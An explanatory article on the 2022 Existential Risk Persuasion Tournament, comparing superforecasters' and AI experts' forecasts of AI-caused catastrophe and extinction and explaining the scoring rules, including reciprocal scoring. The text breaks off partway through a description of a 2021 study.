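# Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree on extinction risk

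## Background: who the two groups are and how forecasts are scored

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert on artificial intelligence gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about one-eighth as high. (The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked.) There is no known answer to check these forecasts against. Superforecasters are generalists who out-predicted nearly everyone else in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that came due within two years. The AI experts took part because of their knowledge of one field. The figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament.

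### Where superforecasters come from

The idea grew out of research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who later co-founded FRI. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But the specialists had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and ran no contest with public winners and losers. The book therefore doesn't prove that experts do no better than chance, though people often cite it for that claim.

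From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which five academic teams forecast answers to the kind of questions that intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

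Each year the project gave the title of superforecaster to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them together in elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back toward the average the following year. Some of the experts the project consulted had predicted that it would, because among thousands of people some will finish near the top by luck. In the second year, five teams of twelve beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) also cites a comparison in which superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions, even though the analysts had access to classified information (Karvetski, 2021, *Superforecasters*).

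Superforecasters' record seems to reflect both their ability and the conditions they worked under. They scored above the average forecaster on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, but they also answered more questions, revised their answers more often and worked in teams that argued more and shared more information. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) describes them as "partly discovered and partly created".

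The questions ranged too widely for anyone to become a superforecaster by mastering one subject. The superforecasters all had college degrees, and their fields included law, pharmacy, photography and venture capital. Mellers and colleagues call them "super-generalists".

### What each group can know

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited two groups, superforecasters and experts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Superforecasters qualified through a scored record of past predictions. To select the experts, two analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work histories, and a third person settled the cases on which they disagreed. An expert's credentials therefore show that they know a great deal about AI, but not how good they are at making numerical forecasts.

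Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, made the case for each side in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The case for the experts is that AI may be changing so fast that only people at the frontier can see where it is going. They know how the systems work and how performance has grown with computing power and data, and they may have thought for years about how such a system could escape human control. A generalist with a few weeks to read up may miss something important. Superforecasters' track records could also be misleading if the coming decades look nothing like the period in which they built them.

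Superforecasters' expertise is mostly in prediction itself. They have learned from hundreds of scored questions how often they are right when they feel fairly sure. They start from base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened before) and revise their forecasts in small steps. In Karvetski's data, a superforecaster made almost 11 forecasts per question and shifted by 3.6 percentage points at a time. Hadshar suggests that they may also be less prone to groupthink than people who share a field, but warns that there is little evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects like AI.

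Expertise and good forecasting sometimes go together. Mellers and colleagues point to meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, whose probabilities are reliable within their own trades. These people make the same sort of prediction repeatedly and soon learn the outcome. AI researchers get quick feedback on whether a training run worked, but neither they nor superforecasters have ever had feedback on a prediction of human extinction.

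### How a probability is scored

When a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, the day should still stay dry one time in five, so a single dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. To judge forecasters, researchers need a rule that scores each probability against its outcome, and they need scores from many forecasts.

The IARPA contest used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 standing for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by December, and so a 20% chance that it will survive. It falls. The score adds up the squared gaps for both possibilities:

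(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

If the government had survived, the sum would have been 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a 50/50 forecast always scores 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score, so it helps to check the scale before comparing scores from different sources.

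The logarithmic score, or log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, the score is −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the government falls and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it survives. Again, lower is better.

The Brier and log scores give similar results on everyday questions but differ sharply for probabilities near zero. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 1.960 and 1.996. These are nearly the same, although the first person thought the event ten times as likely. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty. The log score is therefore much more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, but one bad miss can outweigh an otherwise good record.

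Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. If someone believes the chance is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The second term is the same whatever they report. The first is zero only when q equals p, so reporting a probability that is more extreme or more cautious than they believe worsens their average score.

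Researchers also look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Karvetski compared superforecasters with volunteers on a public forecasting website, using 108 questions that both groups had answered. When the volunteers gave probabilities close to zero (0.4% on average), the events happened 6.5% of the time. Across the whole range of probabilities, the volunteers' forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by 6.8 percentage points on average, and the superforecasters' by 1.4. Karvetski wrote this for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and anyone could sign up to be one of the volunteers. The study is good evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated on questions of this kind, which stayed open for 214 days on average, but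 it doesn't compare them with specialists.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A useful forecaster also gives high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. Superforecasters in the same data gave an average of 74% to outcomes that occurred and 12% to those that did not. The Brier score measures both qualities, with lower scores being better, and superforecasters averaged 0.166 compared with the volunteers' 0.259.

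### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Scoring forecasts requires known outcomes, preferably many of them and soon. The question of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 has only one outcome, and few of the people who answered it in 2022 will be alive then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that matter most can take decades to settle and it is debatable how relevant the quicker ones are to them.

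Waiting until 2100 would not help much to show which group's forecast was better. If humanity survives, the AI experts' forecast of 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0018 and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% would get 0.00003. The superforecasters' score would be better, but only by about a hundredth of their average score on an ordinary question. Survival would also be weak evidence for either forecast over the other, since it had a 97% chance under the first and a 99.62% chance under the second. A reader who began evenly split between them would be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' number after waiting 78 years.

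Telling a 3% extinction risk from a 0.38% risk would take many cases, and there is only one world to observe. Across a hundred separate worlds, a 3% risk would cause three extinctions on average, and a 0.38% risk fewer than one. Karger makes the same point about one-in-a-billion events in the Rodriguez and Harris interview. If people forecast a batch of them, most likely none will happen, so the results won't refute either the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million. Karger adds that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%.

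If extinction happened, the experts would have the better log score, 3.5 against the superforecasters' 5.6, but no one would be left to calculate it or to pay or collect a prize. This is a bigger problem than delay, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters face the consequences of their scores whatever happens. If they can collect a prize only when there are survivors, the forecast that pays best is 0%, whatever they believe. Reputation creates the same incentive, because forecasters can be remembered as right about extinction only if it doesn't happen.

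For dates after 2030 the XPT's organizers therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a substitute with difficulties of its own.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, because in earlier writing "risk from AI" could mean anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity. The tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. FRI's 2023 follow-up study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, used the term "existential catastrophe" instead. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines the term.

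| Term | What has to happen | Where FRI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | At least 10% of the people alive die within five years | 2022 tournament |
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | 2022 tournament |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or it collapses for good: for at least a million years, starting before 2100, either world output stays under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays under 1 million | 2023 study |

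An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A war that killed a billion people in two years would be a catastrophe, but neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. If the population fell to 4,000 and the survivors' descendants repopulated the planet, the tournament would count that as extinction, but the 2023 study would not count it as an existential catastrophe. Half a million people barely subsisting for a million years would be an existential catastrophe under the study's definition but not extinction under the tournament's.

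Other writers use the last term more broadly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could include a future where billions of people live on but have permanently lost any say over what happens. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10% by 2120. Hadshar warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100.

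Mixing definitions can easily create or hide a disagreement. The AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.13%, so the experts' forecast was less than six times as high. Comparing the experts' 12% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would make the gap look more than thirtyfold.

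## The 2022 tournament and its AI results

Ord's 10% was one philosopher's estimate. Tetlock and Karger wanted something broader, but Karger recalls in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock found only scattered sources, such as a few think-tank reports and a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly. In the summer of 2021 they applied for a grant to ask a large group of people the same precisely worded questions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022.

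The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others had worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

### How the tournament worked

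Participants made their forecasts in four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. The organizers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
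4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams, and its members made their final changes.

Forecasters also had to explain their numbers at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words. The two groups could not argue directly with each other until the third stage, so the first-stage forecasts show what each group thought before they met.

All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money would go into the largest AI training run by 2024. McCluskey (2023), one of the superforecasters, puts the total at 59 questions in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts it at 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates.

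Phil Tetlock's research team told applicants in *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* that they would compete on both accuracy and persuasiveness. To reward persuasion, the organizers paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. They also set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule.

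For the later dates, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger says that only the predictions about other people earned money, and that FRI mainly reports participants' own forecasts. Hadshar counts the incentives as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys. The incentives may have made people think harder, but by Karger's account nobody gained or lost anything by giving 3% instead of 0.3% as their own forecast of extinction by 2100.

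McCluskey remembers the rule differently, as scoring people on how closely their forecasts matched the median forecast of participants they had not interacted with. If others had the same impression, some may have shifted their answers toward the median they expected.

### The forecasts for AI

Hadshar gives these medians for the two groups:

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
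|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts falls from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk they forecast after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for the AI experts.

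Dividing each group's extinction forecast for 2100 by its catastrophe forecast gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians may not match any individual forecaster's view. But they suggest that both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably not cause extinction, and that they disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe was.

The forecasts behind these medians varied a lot. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median is the 15th-highest answer. The five who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so at least three of them thought extinction less likely than the median superforecaster, who gave 0.38%.

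Reporting the superforecasters' median to two decimal places also overstates its precision. Among the 78 who answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast was 0.225%, about 40% lower than when the other ten superforecasters were included.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published confidence intervals for its medians that look narrow. One reader pointed out under FRI's announcement of the results that, for extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom. Another replied that the interval measures uncertainty about the group's median, not how far apart its members' forecasts were. People tend to round their forecasts, so many answers may cluster near the middle, and the interval can then be narrow even when the highest and lowest answers are very far apart.

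The groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The organizers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities and asked when one would exist. The experts' median answer was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what such systems would do to the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this may help explain their disagreement about risk, because people can expect AI to have the same abilities and still disagree about how quickly and carefully the world will use them.

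The survey after the tournament seems to support this. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy as much as that would. The superforecasters who responded gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, up from 0.225%, and the AI experts gave 6%, up from 2%. Even under that assumption, the experts' figure was six times as high.

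But the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey, in the wording that Hadshar quotes, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and the experts as a whole gave 6%, the same figures as in the survey. If respondents took the survey question literally, much of the apparent increase could come from counting other causes of extinction.

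### How AI compares with other risks

These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The figures for pathogens come from the survey after the tournament. The project's funders had worried that discussing these risks might spread dangerous information, so the organizers kept the question out of the tournament itself. They asked separately about the total, which is why it doesn't equal the sum of the other rows.

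Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives about 2% for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI. So although the superforecasters thought the overall risk from AI was low, they saw an AI catastrophe as much more likely than a nuclear one to lead to extinction.

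When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. FRI then asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second, while experts still put AI first.

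Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for the total risk. Their medians were 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, compared with the superforecasters' 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI in percentage points, the measure FRI uses. As a ratio, the gap was only slightly larger for AI, at eightfold, than for nuclear weapons, at about sevenfold. Karger puts the nuclear experts' forecast of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.5% and the superforecasters' at 0.07%, though there were only about ten nuclear experts.

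The choice of measure depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the damage it would do will get a result eight times as large with the AI experts' figure as with the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% will care more about whether the risk starts at 12% or 2%.

The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, that asteroids and other causes outside human control would lead to extinction by 2100. Karger had thought that experts might simply give higher numbers for every unlikely event, and this result is evidence against that. However, forecasters can use a historical record to estimate the risk from asteroid impacts, but not from AI catastrophes. Experts could still be prone to overestimating small risks when they have no such record.

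According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were more worried about AI were on average also more worried about biological threats and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that they may share a belief about how fragile the world is, whatever the threat. Or they may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, for example by making it easier to create a pathogen. It's also possible that some people are just too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Karger says the results can't separate these explanations.

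The correlation makes it unlikely that the disagreement about AI risk comes only from different views of the technology. Two people could agree on how capable AI will be and how hard it will be to control, yet give very different forecasts because only one of them trusts governments and companies to respond in time.

### How little the forecasts moved

In the first stage, before the discussions began, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the experts' median fell from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

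Karger gives the change little weight. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold (a p-value below 0.05) only if the forecasts were independent, and the forecasters had been reading each other's arguments for months. Many more experts than superforecasters had also dropped out, which makes it harder to compare the initial forecasts with the final ones. The experts may have become less worried because someone persuaded them, or because of news at the time about growing attention to AI safety.

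McCluskey points out that superforecasters became more skeptical during the discussions, which took them further from the AI experts' view. The gap narrowed only because the AI experts' forecasts fell by more. The experts on existential risk in general showed no clear trend.

AI experts shifted much more on the cost of the largest AI training run, cutting their median forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, according to McCluskey. He says forecasts converged more on this question than on most others about AI. This may not mean much, since he counts 33 superforecasters but only two AI experts on a similar optional question, about the most computing power used in an AI experiment. Karger says there was too little data on the short-run questions to measure convergence properly, and considers this a flaw in the project.

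Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities in the mathematically correct way as evidence arrives. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that events would soon embarrass them.

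The participants may also have run out of new things to tell each other. McCluskey says the discussion phases lasted nearly three months but produced very little after the first couple of weeks, and that other teams rarely thought of anything important that McCluskey's own team had missed. Even an ideal reasoner would stop changing a forecast once the arguments began to repeat. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't explain why the two groups drew such different conclusions from the same arguments.

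### What participants thought of the debate

Karger followed the discussions as they happened. He found some excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and they would go back and forth without making progress.

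McCluskey thought that 59 questions were far too many, and would rather have spent the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. On the website, participants had to search many pages for new comments, and they often entered their forecasts in the wrong order, so that others couldn't see them.

McCluskey was also unimpressed by the experts. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt as well informed about AI risk as any of the experts in those discussions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough at the reasons for thinking otherwise. McCluskey had the most success with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand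 cause and effect. After McCluskey suggested the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, the person came to think that the problem might be solvable.

McCluskey's biggest change of mind was about the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, not about AI. After someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count as such a cause, and the organizers confirmed it, McCluskey raised the forecast from 0.01% to 2%, hundreds of times the superforecasters' median.

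An expert who replied to McCluskey's account had a better experience. This expert reported persuading quite a few people to raise their forecasts, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but thought the overall change was small. McCluskey counts 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts on the question about extinction from AI, and suspects that being outnumbered put mild social pressure on the AI experts to lower their forecasts.

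Another participant, Damien Laird, blamed the format. Laird had often changed views in conversation, but could not recall ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Laird kept wanting to set up calls to explore the disagreements. McCluskey described Laird as more competent and diligent than most of the superforecasters in the tournament.

Other participants described similar problems in the comments under FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought a group of three to five might have felt more like a team. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

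Karger agrees that engagement varied, but says that participants put in more effort than in any earlier study of these questions, and that critics can always say people should have spent longer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. This is probably the tournament's best evidence that low effort wasn't the main problem. It doesn't answer Laird's objection, because the most active participants used the same comment threads as everyone else. Karger now thinks the organizers should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

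The Unjournal, an organization that publishes research evaluations, released two evaluations of FRI's tournament report. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) came out on July 29 and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on August 1. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to check whether the journal article had dealt with the evaluators' criticisms. *Deep Analysis*, which reports the results, lists complaints that the organizers gave participants no training, that the confidence intervals didn't properly capture the uncertainty, and that nobody had estimated how far the forecasts depended on one another. The last problem is also why Karger distrusts the apparent convergence.

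The evaluation also raised the possibility of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, because the organizers had shown participants earlier published forecasts of the same risks. Karger is somewhat reassured that the sample of experts wasn't too unusual because their answers closely match earlier surveys. That match is much weaker evidence if participants had already seen the survey figures.

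According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article concedes one possible mistake. The tournament borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer, but participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The article acknowledges that people find it easier to change their minds in private, before publicly committing to a position, and suggests that a future tournament could keep forecasts anonymous throughout.

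## What predicting other people's forecasts revealed

For dates after 2030, the XPT's organizers paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They call this method reciprocal scoring and skill at it intersubjective accuracy. In both groups, the people who were best at it tended to think extinction less likely. Whether this is a reason to trust the lower forecasts, as some readers think, depends on what it takes to do well under reciprocal scoring.

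### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits forecasters with good track records into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions win bigger prizes. The organizers can work out the scores as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

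Suppose five panelists estimate the chance that a pandemic will kill 100 million people by 2100. They answer 4%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40%, so the median is 10%. Maya predicted a median of 12% and Tom predicted 30%. Each starts with $50 and loses 10 cents for every squared percentage point of error, whether or not the pandemic ever happens. Maya missed by 2 points, so she loses 40 cents and keeps $49.60. Tom missed by 20 points, so he loses $40 and keeps $10.

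In the 2021 studies, people's answers counted both as their own forecasts and as their predictions of the panel's forecasts. XPT participants gave the two separately, so Tom could have given 30% as his own forecast and still won by predicting 10% for the panel.

### Why honest effort can be the best strategy

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with a small game. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three write the same number. Once all three have settled on the same number, whichever it is, nobody gains by switching, because an answer that doesn't match earns nothing. Economists call each of these three outcomes an equilibrium, but only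 the one at 500 million requires serious modeling.

Now suppose the players know that one of them always does the modeling, though they may not know who, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer. Then the only way to win is to match that player's answer, which requires doing the modeling.

The proposal also contains a more general model. A forecaster puts in effort e and gets an estimate x of the true quantity θ. The estimate is right on average and has variance 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then reports the number f that maximizes

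−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

Here m is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best report is a weighted average:

f = [α × (best guess of θ) + π × (best guess of m)] / (α + π)

A forecaster who knows only x has x as their best guess of θ. If everyone else reports honestly, their errors cancel out and their average is θ, so x is also the best guess of m. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting x, their honest belief. The expected loss from inaccuracy is then (α + π)/e, so a bigger prize justifies more effort.

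This fails when forecasters think the others are wrong. Suppose someone believes the risk of extinction from AI is 3%, expects the others to average 0.4%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best report is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.66%, far below their actual belief. Karger and colleagues favor using superforecasters because they want each team to believe that the other is unbiased and cares about its record. Otherwise, they warn, forecasters who think the other team is obsessed with biological war may copy that obsession instead of studying the question.

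Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language may ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance, so the organizers need to keep team membership secret.

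Even experienced forecasters don't always report what they believe. After one of the 2021 studies, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their actual beliefs, by about 15% on average.

The XPT could hardly meet the condition about bias, because participants knew which group they were predicting and had seen the two groups argue. It asked for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so they didn't have to adjust their own toward the crowd's. But this also meant the prize rewarded work on their own forecasts only if that work helped them predict other people's.

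### When the whole panel is wrong

Suppose the true chance of the pandemic Maya and Tom were asked about was 30%, and most of the panel had relied on the same flawed study. Maya gets $49.60 with the wrong number, while Tom gets $10 with the right one. The same problem arises in the model if everyone's estimate is too low by the same amount. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, but the average is wrong, and extra effort only brings the forecasts closer to that wrong average.

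The second 2021 study includes a real example of forecasters being wrong together. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams, each of about a dozen accurate forecasters, how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives that year, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). But their pooled median for deaths in 2020 without a sudden change of policy was 280,000, and the real number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. A forecaster who predicted those medians perfectly would have earned the full prize for predicting other people's forecasts, even though both medians were far too low.

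The actual toll for 2020 was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. They had allowed about a one-in-four chance of a number that high, so their miss was less of a failure than it looks. Still, the central forecast was wrong even though the teams agreed. In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". A panel that is wrong about extinction by 2100 may never find out, whereas the Covid forecasters could discover their error within months.

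### Better predictors gave lower risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources, so the pattern isn't specific to AI. For AI, Hadshar compares the median forecasts of each whole group with those of its best predictors, the top fifth by reciprocal score:

| Outcome caused by AI | All superforecasters | Best predictors among them | All AI experts | Best predictors among them |
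|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. The superforecasters who predicted best put it at less than a quarter of their whole group's figure. The difference was much smaller for catastrophe by 2100, where the median was 2.13% for all superforecasters and 1.82% for the best predictors among them.

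The best predictors in the two groups also disagreed less with each other than the full groups did. In the full groups, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', but among the best predictors it was less than three times as high. For catastrophe by 2100, the ratio fell from almost six to under two. This result would be striking in a larger sample, but the top fifth contained sixteen superforecasters and only five AI experts, so each expert median is the middle of just five answers.

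### Why AI-risk proponents overestimated other people's forecasts

Karger and colleagues report in their journal article on the tournament that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts about AI. The proponents' own forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, which fits the researchers' suggestion that participants were looking for confirming evidence.

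The overestimation may have more ordinary explanations. People often overestimate how much others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. The participants may also have been generalizing from the people they knew. According to a passage of the tournament report quoted by a reader of FRI's announcement, about 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that community worry about AI, and someone who mostly discusses AI with them could overestimate how worried everyone else is.

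The overestimation is a mistake about what other people believe, so it doesn't show that the proponents were wrong about AI. It matters more if they had counted other people's agreement as evidence for their own view. An expert who believes that the superforecasters' median is 5% should lower their own forecast at least a little on learning that it is 0.38%, unless they give no weight to superforecasters' judgment.

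The scoring rule can also make worried people look like worse predictors. Suppose two people are equally inclined to assume that others share their views. One predicts that the superforecasters' median for extinction will be 0.01%, and the other predicts 5%. The actual median is 0.38%, so the first misses by 0.37 percentage points and the second by 4.62. Under the squared-distance rule used in the 2021 studies, the second person's penalty is about 156 times as large. Forecasts can't fall below zero, so when the median is this low, a guess can be too high by much more than it can be too low. A rule based on ratios would penalize the first person more, because 0.01% is too low by a factor of 38 and 5% is too high by a factor of 13.

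### Does the skill extend to extinction?

Anyone who concludes that people are right about extinction because they predict others' forecasts well must assume that such people are also good forecasters in general, and that their skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away.

Some evidence links reciprocal scores to forecasting skill on short-range questions. Hadshar says the scores correlate with short-range accuracy, and the 2022 proposal cites research by Pavel Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein, who found that measures of this kind help identify talented forecasters. This would be very useful if it held more widely. A participant in the original Good Judgment Project explains in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and that building a long enough record took nine months.

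The other of the two 2021 studies also supports reciprocal scoring, but it tested something slightly different. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- One group could win $100 bonuses for being close to the actual outcomes.
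- Another could win them for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
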